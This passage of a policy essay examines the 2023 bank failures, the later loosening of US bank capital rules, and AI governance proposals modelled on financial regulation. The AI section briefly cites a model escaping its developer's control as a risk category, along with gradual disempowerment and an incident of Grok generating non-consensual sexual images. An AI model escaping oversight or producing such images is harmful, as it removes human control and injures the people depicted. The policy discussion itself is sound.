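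Signature Bank of New York, where Barney Frank was on the board, had about $110 billion of assets and many customers in the cryptocurrency business. It lost about a fifth of its deposits within hours that Friday, and regulators closed it on Sunday. First Republic, a San Francisco bank that made large, cheap mortgages to rich customers, lost about $100 billion of deposits in March. Eleven large banks deposited $30 billion with it to show their confidence, but regulators closed it on 1 May and sold it to JPMorgan.

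### Small enough for lighter rules, but rescued as systemic

American law normally requires the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) to deal with a failed bank in whatever way costs its insurance fund least, which may mean that uninsured depositors lose money. The systemic-risk exception lets the FDIC protect them if the cheapest method would seriously harm the economy or financial stability. Two-thirds of the members of both the FDIC's and the Federal Reserve's boards must recommend using the exception, and the Treasury secretary must agree after consulting the president. On 12 March officials invoked it for SVB and Signature and guaranteed all their deposits, but shareholders lost their money. The FDIC first estimated that protecting uninsured depositors would cost about $16 billion, and it recovered the cost through a charge on other banks.

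The same evening, the Federal Reserve announced the Bank Term Funding Program, which lent to banks for up to a year against Treasuries and similar bonds. Unusually, it valued the bonds at face value, so a bank could borrow 100 against a bond worth 80 and no longer had to sell it at a loss to repay depositors. The programme stopped the kind of fire sale that had exposed SVB, but it was most generous to banks that had taken the most interest-rate risk.

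SVB and Signature were too small for the strictest rules, yet officials treated their failures as a threat to the whole system. In his letter introducing the Federal Reserve's (2023) April review, Michael Barr, then its vice chair for supervision, concluded that a bank's distress can spread even if the bank is not especially large, closely tied to other firms or hard to replace. The G-SIB score measures those three features.

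SVB's losses mattered to other banks because those banks had similar losses. Erica Jiang and colleagues estimated in 2023 that about a tenth of American banks had larger unrecognised losses than SVB relative to their assets. SVB was unusual mainly in how much it depended on uninsured depositors. The IMF, BIS and FSB had warned in 2009 that firms too small to matter individually can matter as a group, but an asset threshold applies to each firm separately.

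The rescue does not prove that a systemic crisis would otherwise have followed. Officials had one weekend to decide and would have been blamed for a panic, while other banks bore the cost of the guarantee. But people in both parties think the danger was real. Michelle Bowman, who voted for the 2019 rules and now holds Barr's former post, also says that SVB's failure spread quickly to Signature and First Republic and threatened the banking system, according to Dünya's *Fed Başkan Yardımcısından SBV itirafı*.

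### Would the old rules have caught it?

Under the full liquidity rule, SVB would have been short of liquid assets at the end of every month from March 2022 to February 2023. Its ratio would have been 91% in December, about $8 billion short, and 83% in February, about $14 billion short. It would have passed the reduced version of the rule every month.

Meeting the full rule would not have saved SVB from the run, however. The February shortfall implies that the rule assumed net outflows of about $80 billion over 30 days, but SVB's customers withdrew or were about to withdraw more than $140 billion in two days. A bank that met the rule exactly would have run out of liquid assets on the second day. Such a bank could also have met the rule with long-dated Treasuries, which lose value when rates rise.

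The old rule might have helped more a year earlier, because it would have required SVB to publish its liquidity ratio every quarter and practise turning its bonds into cash. SVB was already failing its own liquidity tests, one of which projected a funding gap of $35 billion in April 2022, according to PYMNTS's *New SVB Report Says Finance Risks Can’t Be Handled at Meetings Speed*. Managers responded partly by switching to milder assumptions, which they could not have done with the required ratio because regulators set its assumptions.

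The old capital rule would have revealed less. It would have deducted losses on bonds available for sale, lowering SVB's CET1 ratio from 12.1% to 10.4%, still far above the required 7%. Most of SVB's losses were on bonds held to maturity, and neither the old rule nor the new one deducted those losses.

Annual stress tests would probably have been misleading. The Congressional Research Service's *Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank, and P.L. 115-174* points out that the Federal Reserve's severe scenario for 2022 assumed falling interest rates. SVB's bonds would have gained value in that scenario. The bank would also have had to design tests around its own weaknesses, but the managers who removed the hedges would have been in charge of those tests.

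The strictest of the old rules might not have applied to SVB. They covered banks with at least $250 billion of assets or $10 billion of foreign exposure. SVB crossed only the second threshold, in 2020, and might have stayed below it if the rules had still been in force. Signature and First Republic had no holding companies, so Dodd-Frank's stricter standards for holding companies would not have covered them even at the original $50 billion threshold.

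The old rules would probably have forced SVB to deal with its liquidity problem sooner, but there is little evidence that they would have prevented its failure. The Federal Reserve's review concluded that the changes had produced a weaker framework for a bank like SVB, but conceded that higher requirements "may not have prevented" the failure (quoted in regreport.info, *Bank’s board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB*, 2023).

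### Rules, managers or supervisors

Barr's review blamed SVB's managers and directors first. Executives' pay depended on short-term earnings and share returns, with no measure of risk, and the bank had exceeded its own limits on interest-rate risk on and off since 2017.

It also found that supervisors had been slow. SVB had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. Yet supervisors rated its liquidity strong in May 2021 and still satisfactory in August 2022. They spent more than seven months preparing an agreement that would have required SVB to fix its problems, and the bank failed before they delivered it. Part of the delay came from SVB's growth, which moved it to a new supervisory team in 2021. The new examiners hesitated to downgrade a bank that their colleagues had just rated satisfactory.

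The disputed finding is that the 2019 rules and a change in supervisory policy had made supervisors less assertive. According to the review, examiners did not want to appear to apply large-bank standards to smaller banks against policymakers' wishes. They may also have had too much work. Insurance Journal's *Fed Plans Broad Revamp of Bank Oversight After SVB Failure* (2023) reports that the number of supervisors had fallen by 3% while banks' assets grew by 37%.

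Critics thought Barr had blamed deregulation for ordinary mistakes. In a report quoted by the law firm Davis Polk, a group of experts led by Sheila Bair, who ran the FDIC in 2008, said SVB had violated "Banking 101" principles. The American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa from the Fed* argued that Barr's review should have blamed inflation and the Federal Reserve's own interest-rate rises instead of the 2018 reform. That September, the Federal Reserve's inspector general also focused on supervisors, who had not adapted as SVB grew larger and more complex.

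Bowman had wanted an outside review since 2023, and in March 2026 the Federal Reserve announced that it had hired the consulting firm Starling to review Silicon Valley Bank's failure (ABA Banking Journal, *Fed commissions independent review of Silicon Valley Bank failure*, 2026). There was some reason for a second review, because Federal Reserve staff had written the first in under seven weeks. Bowman announced the first results on 18 September (*Speech by Vice Chair for Supervision Bowman on initial findings*, 2026).

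Starling found that supervisors knew, or should have known, about SVB's main weaknesses by March 2022. Examiners thought doing nothing was personally safer than risking a mistake, and it was unclear who had the authority to decide. This is inaction bias again, in individual examiners rather than a committee. Barr's review also described supervisors seeking consensus and ever more evidence, so the two reviews largely agree about how supervision failed.

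They disagree about why supervisors were slow to act. According to Once (2026), in *Fed supervisors knew SVB was vulnerable — and failed to act*, Bowman said that tailoring had not caused the delays, and that Randal Quarles, the vice chair who led the 2019 changes, had stepped down in October 2021, before the problems became most apparent. The timing of his departure is a weak defence of tailoring, because rules and habits can outlast the official who introduced them. Even if tailoring did not delay supervisors, it may have mattered because it removed the full liquidity requirement.

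In October, Bowman added that supervisors had raised 54 formal matters with SVB since 2019 but that none addressed its core interest-rate and liquidity risks, according to The Ritz Herald's *Fed’s Bowman Calls for Clearer Accountability in Bank Supervision After SVB Lessons*. But the earlier review lists six findings on liquidity management in November 2021 and one on interest-rate models a year later. Her claim holds only if criticising how a bank models a risk does not count as addressing the risk. That distinction is partly reasonable, since SVB could have improved its models without selling any bonds.

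In his review, Barr said that social media had fuelled the withdrawals, but an analysis for Starling found that 96% of posts about the run appeared after the failure had become inevitable. Investors could still have warned one another privately.

Both sides had an interest in their conclusions. Barr had been in charge of supervision for the last eight months before SVB failed, and Bowman had voted for the rules that her review cleared. In a June letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), senators objected that Starling seemed closely connected to Quarles. Several former Federal Reserve employees refused to take part, according to American Banker's *Fed SVB probe pledges to be apolitical. Observers aren't so sure*.

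The first findings were also based on limited evidence. Campbell described them as an assessment of three earlier government reviews (*SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later*, 2026). A later interim report used interviews with 16 employees of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, which supervised SVB. Appel still blamed the Board's decisions (*The Fed should finally admit that deregulatory tailoring failed*, 2026). Bowman nevertheless cited the review in testimony published on 30 November, which also described how she was restructuring supervision (EconoTimes, *Fed's Bowman details bank supervision overhaul after SVB failure*, 2026).

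### Credit Suisse

Lighter rules for smaller banks cannot explain the fall of Credit Suisse, which was a G-SIB with a capital surcharge, loss-absorbing debt and a resolution plan. At the end of 2022, its CET1 ratio was 14.1% and its liquidity coverage ratio was 144%, both well above their minimums.

Years of scandals and trading losses led Credit Suisse's customers to withdraw about 110 billion francs in the last quarter of 2022. On 15 March 2023, days after SVB failed, Credit Suisse's largest shareholder said it would not invest more. The share price plunged and withdrawals accelerated. The Swiss central bank offered a loan of up to 50 billion francs, but withdrawals continued. On 19 March the government announced that UBS would buy Credit Suisse for 3 billion francs, with a government guarantee against some losses and up to 200 billion francs of further central bank loans.

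A parliamentary inquiry found in 2024 that the Swiss regulator had let Credit Suisse's parent bank use generous values for its subsidiaries, which inflated its capital ratio. As with Bear Stearns in 2008, lenders and customers left while the official figures were still acceptable.

The authorities could have followed the resolution plan, which would have turned bonds into shares and left the bank independent. That October, the FSB concluded that the plan had been a workable alternative, although it saw unresolved legal problems with converting bonds held in other countries. Karin Keller-Sutter, the finance minister, argued that using the plan might have set off an international financial crisis. Nobody had tried such a plan on a G-SIB, and new equity might not have brought the customers back.

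Instead the regulator wrote off about 16 billion francs of Credit Suisse's riskiest bonds, although shareholders, who normally lose everything first, still received UBS shares. A Swiss court ruled in October 2025 that the write-off was unlawful, and the regulator said it would appeal. The sale also left Switzerland with only one G-SIB, UBS, whose assets are about twice the size of the national economy. No other Swiss bank is large enough to buy UBS if it gets into trouble.

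## How and why the rules have been loosened since 2023

Four months after Silicon Valley Bank failed, American regulators proposed a large increase in big banks' capital requirements. By December 2026 they were about to reduce those requirements instead.

Regulators can weaken a rule in several ways, of which repeal is the easiest for outsiders to notice. In December 2025 the Federal Reserve rescinded a 2023 policy statement that the same bank activity, with the same risks, should face the same rules. Barr (2025) dissented, arguing that the replacement would encourage banks to shop for the most lenient rules. Recalibration keeps the rule but changes the numbers, as regulators did with the eSLR in November 2025. Delay keeps old requirements in place, as when the Federal Reserve froze banks' stress capital buffers in February 2026. Non-use means that regulators don't use a power they still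 have under the law. The FSOC has not designated a nonbank firm since MetLife in December 2014.

An authority can also lose the staff or data it needs to apply its rules. Barr (2026) says in *Statement on Bank Capital Proposals by Governor Michael S. Barr* that the Federal Reserve had cut its supervisory staff by more than 30%. A smaller loss would come from raising a size threshold to €350 billion, which would cut one group of banks that report G-SIB data by 60%, according to Walker (2026) in *Basel G-Sib rule change could spare 24 banks reporting*. The Office of Financial Research, which collects data for the FSOC, faced a more serious threat in June 2025, when Senate Republicans tried to use a budget bill to cut nearly $300 million of its funding. The Senate's parliamentarian ruled that the provision did not belong in such a bill.

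Some of these changes may be improvements. Recalibration can correct a mistake, so the case for each change depends on the details.

### The proposal of 2023

The Basel Committee agreed the last parts of Basel III in 2017, and bankers call them the "endgame". They limit how far banks can reduce their risk-weighted assets by using their own models. In July 2023 Barr said his plan would require the largest banks to hold another $2 of capital for every $100 of risk-weighted assets, as The Wealth Advisor reported. The estimated increase in required capital was 16% for all the affected holding companies, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026), and 19% for the biggest banks, according to Banking Dive.

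Patrick McHenry, the Republican chairman of the House Financial Services Committee, complained that Barr was using failures at a few banks to justify the plan. He was partly right, because much of the increase came from trading and operational risk (losses from events such as fraud and cyberattacks), neither of which caused the failures of 2023. But the plan would also have made more banks deduct unrealised losses on some of their bonds from capital, which would have addressed a weakness at Silicon Valley Bank.

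Banks campaigned against the plan, including with television advertisements during football games, and warned that families and businesses would pay more for credit. In September 2024 Barr outlined a milder version that would have raised capital requirements for the largest banks by 9%. Regulators never formally proposed it, and Bowman replaced him as vice chair for supervision in 2025. Mayer Brown's *US Banking Regulators Propose Reforms to Capital Requirements* (2026) attributes the failure of the 2023 proposal to opposition from Congress, the industry and Federal Reserve governors.

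Banks had allies among their customers. A company that uses hedges from a bank to fix its fuel costs, for example, can object to bank capital rules without seeming to defend bankers. Before a congressional hearing in December 2025, the American Bankers Association and the Financial Services Forum, which represents the largest banks, issued a joint statement with 14 other business groups, according to ABA Banking Journal. The Real Estate Roundtable's *Regulators Signal Capital Relief as House Hearing Sharpens Focus on Bank Requirements* (2025) describes a senator's letter asking regulators not to discourage banks from offering hedges.

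### The proposals of March 2026

On 19 March 2026, regulators proposed to revise the Basel III endgame and the G-SIB surcharge, and to lower risk weights for smaller banks. The Federal Reserve staff memo *Basel III proposal, GSIB surcharge proposal, and standardized approach proposal* (Aiken, Barger and colleagues, 2026) estimated the effect on the largest and most international banks.

| Change | Effect on required CET1 capital |
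|---|---|
| Basel III endgame | +1.4% |
| G-SIB surcharge | −3.8% |
| Stress test: trading shock and operational risk | −4.3% |
| Stress test: other changes | +1.9% |
| Total | −4.8% |

The dollar figures differ mainly because people counted different changes. Barr put the surcharge cut at $33 billion, which implies that the total cut of 4.8% is about $42 billion, the figure in Jones Day's *US Banking Agencies Propose Sweeping Overhaul of Capital Framework* (2026). Without the stress test changes, the total is about $21 billion. Barr's figure of $60 billion adds the looser eSLR and uses a slightly broader measure of capital. *Courting Crisis* (Kress 2026), written with the economists behind the Money and Banking website, gives an estimate of $88 billion, which is hard to reconcile with the others. Even the staff's figures show a clear reduction, though large banks would still have far more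 capital than in 2008.

The staff justified the biggest reduction as removing an overlap. The new Basel rules would require more capital for trading and operational losses, but the stress test already required capital for the same losses, so regulators would remove them from the stress test. The staff expected requirements for these risks to stay about the same. Barr disagreed, calculating that the changes to the trading risk rules and the stress test would together lower the largest banks' overall requirements by 5.8%.

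He also counted more than 20 places where the proposal was materially weaker than the international agreement. Under Basel III, the capital requirement for a bank that uses its own models cannot fall below a floor based on a standard calculation. For trading risk, the American proposal uses the standard calculation as a ceiling instead. Suppose the standard calculation requires 10 of capital. A bank whose model produced 12 would need only 10, and no floor would raise the requirement for a bank whose model produced 6. This is difficult to defend as a way of making requirements more sensitive to risk, because it disregards a bank's model when the model estimates more risk than the standard calculation does.

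One part of the package is stricter. Banks with at least $100 billion of assets would have to count unrealised losses on bonds available for sale, which Silicon Valley Bank did not do. This requirement would be phased in over five years. Kress and his co-authors point out that losses on bonds held to maturity, which made up most of Silicon Valley Bank's unrealised losses, would still not count.

The Federal Reserve's board voted six to one to release the proposals for public comment, with Barr dissenting. On 1 December 2026 Bowman told Congress that she expected a final vote on the Basel rules by the end of the year (Schroeder, 2026, *Bowman*). Portfolio's *Lazít a Fed* (2026) reported that bankers expected the surcharge rule at about the same time and no longer expected major changes. They were still contesting a charge on credit lines that a bank can cancel at any time, such as unused credit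 card limits. These lines currently require no capital, but the proposal would count 10% of the unused amount when calculating capital requirements. Regulators doubted that banks would cancel the lines in a crisis.

### How big banks fought over one indicator

American banks have a particular reason to argue about the surcharge formula. The Federal Reserve fixed the coefficients in its second method in 2015, so a bank's score rises even if the bank grows only as fast as the economy. For example, a bank that scores 400 and grows by 5% a year, in line with national income, would score 510 after five years, and its surcharge would be half a percentage point higher. Walker (2026), in *US-Basel G-Sib surcharge gap widens to biggest on record*, reported in December that six American banks faced higher surcharges at home than under the international method.

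The proposal would divide most of the coefficients by 1.2 and then adjust them each year for growth in nominal GDP, according to American Banker's *Basel, G-SIB proposals lower bank capital across the board*. The annual adjustment fixes a flaw, but the one-time cut is harder to justify. The Federal Reserve chose it to offset the gap that had opened between the two methods since 2019, but Barr objected that the methods measure different things and that there is no reason to expect them to move together. Lisa Cook, another governor, supported the proposals' aims but worried that GDP growth is a poor proxy for growth in the financial system, and that the board would have the same argument again in five to ten years.

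The largest banks agreed that surcharges should fall but disagreed on how to count short-term wholesale funding, which is borrowing that a bank can lose in a run. The current formula divides this funding by the bank's risk-weighted assets and multiplies the result by 350. The proposal would drop the division and count the amount itself. The table compares a large, diversified bank with a smaller investment bank, holding their combined score constant to isolate the effect of the division.

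| | Short-term funding | Risk-weighted assets | Score with division | Score without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diversified bank | $300 billion | $1,500 billion | 70 | 117 |
| Investment bank | $150 billion | $500 billion | 105 | 58 |

If 100 points add half a percentage point to the surcharge, the diversified bank needs about $3.5 billion more capital and the investment bank about $1.2 billion less. Actual banks' positions were consistent with this arithmetic. Volkova (2026) reported in *Clash of titans* that JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America raised concerns about removing the division, while Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley supported the removal. The package as a whole also affects banks very differently. According to Debevoise (2026), the standard deviation of the change in required capital among the nine largest banks is about 8.7%, which is larger than the average change.

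Goldman and Morgan Stanley have the better argument. The score is supposed to measure the harm a bank's failure would do, which depends on how much short-term funding could be withdrawn, regardless of what assets the bank holds. Dividing by risk-weighted assets also lets a bank lower its score by taking on riskier assets. But the public would struggle to follow this dispute, let alone join it, and neither side had a reason to ask for higher surcharges overall. The proposal would also reduce the weight of short-term funding from about 30% of the total score to 20%, the share the Federal Reserve originally intended. The actual share was higher because banks relied on such funding more than expected. Barr thought this showed that the danger was greater than the Federal Reserve had realised, which would be a reason to keep the higher weight.

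### The arguments for and against lower requirements

Supporters of the changes argue that regulators added requirements one by one after 2008 without checking how they worked together. Jerome Powell, then the Federal Reserve's chair, supported a review partly because officials had spent almost two decades since the crisis learning how the rules worked (Powell (2026), in *Statements on Bank Capital Proposals by Chair Jerome H. Powell*). Bowman argued that many requirements had constrained credit and "pushed activity into the less-regulated non-bank sector" (quoted in ABA Banking Journal (2026)). The staff memo gives the example of mortgage servicing. Banks currently have to deduct part of the value of this business from capital, which gives them a reason to leave it to others.

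Kress and his co-authors reply that banks' share of lending to households and companies rose between 2011 and 2016, while requirements were rising. They say that if activity does move, it may move to firms that borrow less than banks, and that regulators should respond to harmful cases by extending the rules to nonbanks. The first point counts against the general claim about migration, but banks could keep a stable total share while losing mortgage business and gaining other business. Extending the rules is the right answer in principle, but bank regulators cannot do it alone, and the FSOC has shown no willingness to do so.

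The evidence that lower requirements would increase lending is weak, since when requirements rose, other lenders replaced much of the credit that banks withheld. Kress and his co-authors expect banks to pay out much of the freed capital to shareholders. The largest banks bought back a record $33 billion of their own shares in the first quarter of 2026, although high profits may explain some of that. Kress and his co-authors also criticise regulators for treating the new requirements as within the optimal range, when estimates of the best capital ratio go as high as 31%.

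Their strongest objection is that regulators justified loosening the eSLR partly by saying that risk-based requirements would still constrain banks, then proposed lowering those requirements. Barr calculated that loosening the eSLR first added 2.3 percentage points to the reduction for the largest banks' subsidiaries. Changes that each look modest can add up to a large one if each relies on protections that the next removes.

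### Britain and the European Union

British and European authorities have also eased or postponed requirements, partly because of US actions. In December 2025 the FPC lowered its benchmark for adequate capital in the British banking system from about 14% to about 13% of risk-weighted assets. The benchmark counts Tier 1 capital, which is CET1 plus certain bonds that absorb losses. One percentage point equals £4 billion for a bank with £400 billion of risk-weighted assets, but the benchmark guides regulators and does not itself bind any bank.

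The FPC's reasons included lower average risk weights, better measurement of risk and the reduced systemic importance of some banks. The first reason is ambiguous, because average risk weights fall when banks make safer loans but also when their models assign lower risk weights to the same loans. In November 2026 Financial News reported that the committee was also planning lower capital floors.

Britain had already postponed the last parts of Basel III to January 2027, and its regulator cited uncertainty about American plans and the competitiveness of British banks. The European Union also cited the United States when it postponed its rules for trading risk, first from 2025 to 2026 and then to 2027. These delays are better evidence of competition between jurisdictions than any comparison of capital ratios, because the authorities themselves gave the reason. Barr fears that a weak American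 version will now start a "race to the bottom". Kevin Warsh, who succeeded Powell, supports international coordination but told Congress that "the Basel endgame is not America's endgame" (ABA Banking Journal, *Fed's Warsh*, 2026).

The European Central Bank has proposed simplifying the rules without lowering resilience. In December 2025 it recommended merging banks' capital buffers into two, only one of which authorities could release in a crisis. This could make banks more willing to use their buffers than they were in 2020. The merger would need new legislation, however, and governments and banks could use the negotiations to ask for lower requirements too.

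### Why regulation weakens between crises

The legal scholar John Coffee describes a "regulatory sine curve", in which regulation tightens sharply after a crash and then gradually weakens. In his explanation, banks care a great deal about each rule and employ permanent lobbyists, while the taxpayers and savers who benefit from the rules each have too little at stake to organise. A crisis temporarily makes voters care, so politicians can win support by passing reforms. Once public attention fades, the details pass to agencies and technical negotiations, where banks have the advantage again.

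Coffee concludes that reformers should pass what they can while people are paying attention. Roberta Romano, another legal scholar, thinks instead that laws written in a panic are often bad and should expire unless lawmakers renew them. Coffee replies that an expiry date gives lobbyists a second chance once the public has stopped paying attention.

Jihad Dagher, an economist at the IMF, examined ten famous booms and busts since the eighteenth century. He found that governments tended to loosen regulation during booms, and that rules adopted after a crash did not always survive the next boom. Because he chose episodes that ended badly, his study cannot show how often governments loosened rules without a later crisis.

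The years since 2023 fit Coffee's theory only in part. New bank collapses led to a stricter proposal within months, but the proposal failed even though the collapses were still recent. The rescue may help explain this, since depositors lost nothing and other banks paid the cost, leaving voters with little to be angry about.

Fading memory is also hard to distinguish from learning, because officials forget a crisis in the same years that they discover what is wrong with the rules. But learning should lead to increases in requirements as well as cuts. The American proposals contain both, but total requirements fall for every size of bank, by 5.2% for large regional banks and 7.8% for the smallest group. Barr also noted that the new rules for smaller banks adopt most of the lower risk weights from the large-bank proposal but few of the higher ones. This pattern fits a general wish to reduce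 requirements better than it fits impartial correction.

### What has lasted

The G-SIB list has survived much better than nonbank designations. *BNP Paribas moves up global systemic bank list, capital buffer rises* (Gandel, 2026) reports that the list has had 29 members every year since 2023. Regulators compile it every year using a set method, so a bank stays on unless its score falls. Each nonbank designation was a separate decision that a court or a new majority could undo.

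Early adoption probably also helped protect the surcharges and liquidity ratios, which most countries wrote into law within a few years of the crisis. The endgame came so late that regulators had to fight for it after public interest had faded. Legislation offers some protection too. A new administration can rewrite the FSOC's designation guidance, but only Congress can abolish the power to designate. This protection is limited because Congress can also loosen rules, as it did in the 2018 Act.

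Some rules were easier to attack because their thresholds and coefficients were fixed in dollars. Banks can fairly complain about this, even if they exaggerate the effect. Bowman is preparing a proposal to update the Federal Reserve's fixed dollar thresholds every five years. Such updates remove one good argument for loosening, but they may also prevent a gradual tightening that lawmakers might have wanted.

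These explanations rest on few cases. A tool can also last but become weaker. For example, if the Federal Reserve adopts its surcharge proposal unchanged, the same eight American banks will remain on the list, but their combined capital requirement will fall by about $33 billion.

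## AI governance proposals modelled on financial stability policy

Most rules for AI deal with accidents, in which a system does something its developer did not intend, or with misuse, in which someone uses a working system to do harm. In 2019 Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe, two researchers on AI policy, argued that this division leaves out harms that a technology contributes to without malfunctioning or being misused. They gave the example of the railways before the First World War. On one interpretation of the war's origins, interlocking timetables pushed governments to mobilise their armies quickly and completely, which helped start a war that few of them wanted.

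Structural AI risk is harm of this type. It arises from how AI changes incentives, dependence and power across society, not from one faulty system or malicious user. "Gradual Disempowerment", a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and co-authors, describes an extreme case. Companies and governments serve people's interests partly because they need people as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI takes over more of these roles, these institutions could drift away from human interests without any AI system rebelling. Replacing staff with AI may be sensible for each employer, much as selling assets after a loss is sensible for each bank. The argument assumes that AI can eventually replace people in nearly every role, and that voters and governments do not correct the drift while they still can.

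Governing AI on the pattern of finance means applying the methods of financial regulation to AI developers, whatever industry uses their products. AI can also threaten the financial system itself, but that is a separate subject. In December 2025 the ESRB's scientific advisers warned that AI could amplify systemic risk, for example if many financial firms relied on similar models from the same few suppliers. The FSB was still working on such risks in 2026. Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* reports that Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, worried about AI-led cyberattacks on American banks. Financial supervisors can address much of this with powers they already have.

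### Systemic risk in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 borrows the term "systemic risk" from finance and places extra duties on developers of general-purpose AI models classified as having it. The Act presumes that a model is capable enough to fall into this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations a computer performs. The European Commission can also designate a model on other grounds. Developers must test these models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and report serious incidents.

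*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2025) divides the EU AI Act's definition of systemic risk into three parts. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, through the model's reach or through harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society. It must be able to spread to the products other companies build on the model. And it must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

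Hacker and colleagues consider it a mistake to require that a systemic risk be specific to the most advanced models, because older and smaller models can also do widespread harm. Suppose 50 welfare offices use an older model to screen applications, and it wrongly rejects 2% of eligible people. If each office has 10,000 eligible applicants, 10,000 people lose money they are entitled to. If the newest models make the same mistake equally often, the risk is not specific to advanced models, so it would not count as systemic under the interpretation that Hacker and colleagues reluctantly think prevails. A model can also drop out of the systemic-risk category because competitors release better ones, even if just as many people still depend on it.

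Hacker and colleagues would define systemic risk more broadly and state separately which developers must meet the extra duties. A compute threshold would then be a practical way to spare small firms and concentrate enforcement, without implying that only the largest models are dangerous.

The code of practice that accompanies the Act narrows its focus further, to four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A single model could cause any of them. Despite its name, the systemic risk category therefore mostly leads to microprudential supervision, in which each developer assesses its own models. Hacker and colleagues also want regulators to consider models that fail together because developers trained them on similar data, and models embedded in platforms or public institutions. For example, Grok, a chatbot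 embedded in the social network X, produced sexual images of people without their consent, and X spread them to a large audience.

### Regulating developers like banks

Training compute is also an unreliable guide to what a model can do. In 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many larger ones at coding and mathematics. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) use this example to argue against compute thresholds. They add that regulators would have to decide whether to count the compute used for failed training runs or for generating training data, and that developers could exploit those rules to stay below the threshold.

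An alternative proposal, published by the Carnegie Endowment, is to regulate the company. Its illustrative wording would cover any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The proposal follows the regulation of banks and insurers rather than that of drugs. A manufacturer's later actions seldom make a medicine more dangerous once it has left the factory, but a failure in a bank's procedures can quickly make a safe product risky.

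Regulating the company also covers dangers that no single model presents. A developer might have one model that can carry out long tasks by itself but lacks secret knowledge about biological weapons, and a weaker model that has that knowledge. The two could be dangerous together. This resembles the argument for designating AIG, whose separate businesses could need cash at the same time.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal is microprudential, and its spending threshold is a cruder test than the G-SIB score, which measures the harm a bank's failure would cause. Their rule would cover a developer that spends $1.2 billion on models it never releases but miss one that spends $800 million on a model that half the country's hospitals rely on.

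Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, combines the two approaches in the framework behind its draft federal bill. The rules apply to developers of very large models if their yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or their yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the government could ask a judge to block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. Harm that builds up slowly across many companies' models would not meet this test.

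Pramila Jayapal, a Democratic congresswoman, has proposed a framework modelled on the oversight of national banks. It would require every AI company to have a federal charter and renew it every ten years. Congress would have to approve companies worth $1 billion or more. Most of the framework supervises individual firms, but one provision addresses the structure of the industry. A company could own AI systems or the infrastructure they run on, but not both, so that chip and cloud companies could not control the models that depend on them. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) notes that the framework does not define "AI company". As of late November, she had not introduced it as a bill.

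### A FINRA for AI

Several proposals from 2026 copy the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for more than 3,000 American brokerage firms. Every brokerage firm that deals with the public has to join, the industry funds FINRA, and the SEC approves its rules.

In April, Thomas (2026) made the case for an AI version in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*. A developer that spends longer on safety tests releases its models later and loses customers, so every developer has a reason to shorten its tests. If all of them have to follow the same rules, a developer no longer loses customers for being careful. Companies also know things about their models that a government agency would struggle to learn, and they can update technical rules faster than Congress can.

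Thomas (2026) reports in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* that by July, Google, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Bessent had all backed versions of a FINRA-style body for frontier AI. Thomas proposes requiring any company with a model trained on at least 10²⁶ FLOP to join. Independent members would hold a majority on the board to limit the industry's influence. A government supervisor could order the body to write a rule by a deadline, and could impose its own rule if the body failed to respond adequately.

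FINRA is an odd model for controlling systemic risk, because its main job is to supervise how individual firms behave. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader*, argues that self-regulatory bodies can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight. Thomas had accepted in July that Congress could in theory give an ordinary agency the same advantages as a self-regulatory body, but he noted that it never does in practice. For example, it does not let civil servants earn the roughly $1 million a year that he expects good AI engineers to cost.

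Thomas's design falls between supervising individual firms and supervising the whole system. Its examiners would check one developer at a time. But the race between developers is a structural cause of risk, and a rule that binds all of them at once could slow it in a way that separate audits could not. Common rules also have a drawback that Barr described in bank stress tests. If every developer prepares its models for the same safety tests, they may all miss the same danger. A committee of the developers' safety officers could warn the board about emerging risks, but nobody would be specifically responsible for adding up risks across the industry. Thomas considered a committee like FSOC as supervisor but rejected it because such committees had "proved cumbersome".

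The idea has stalled for now. In July, Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator. Officials circulated a draft executive order to create a self-regulatory body, but The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported that it went no further. According to Hindustan Times, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk stalled one plan for an industry-funded regulator by speaking to the president. Ramzanali and Lenhart's *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (2026) mentions that Musk had praised Hassabis's essay earlier in the year. On 2 December, Ramzanali and Lenhart still listed a FINRA for AI among the ideas under discussion.

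### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, the White House and several large technology companies agreed on a voluntary accord. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Each company monitors its models during training and use, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent committee of the board reviews the results and makes sure problems are fixed.

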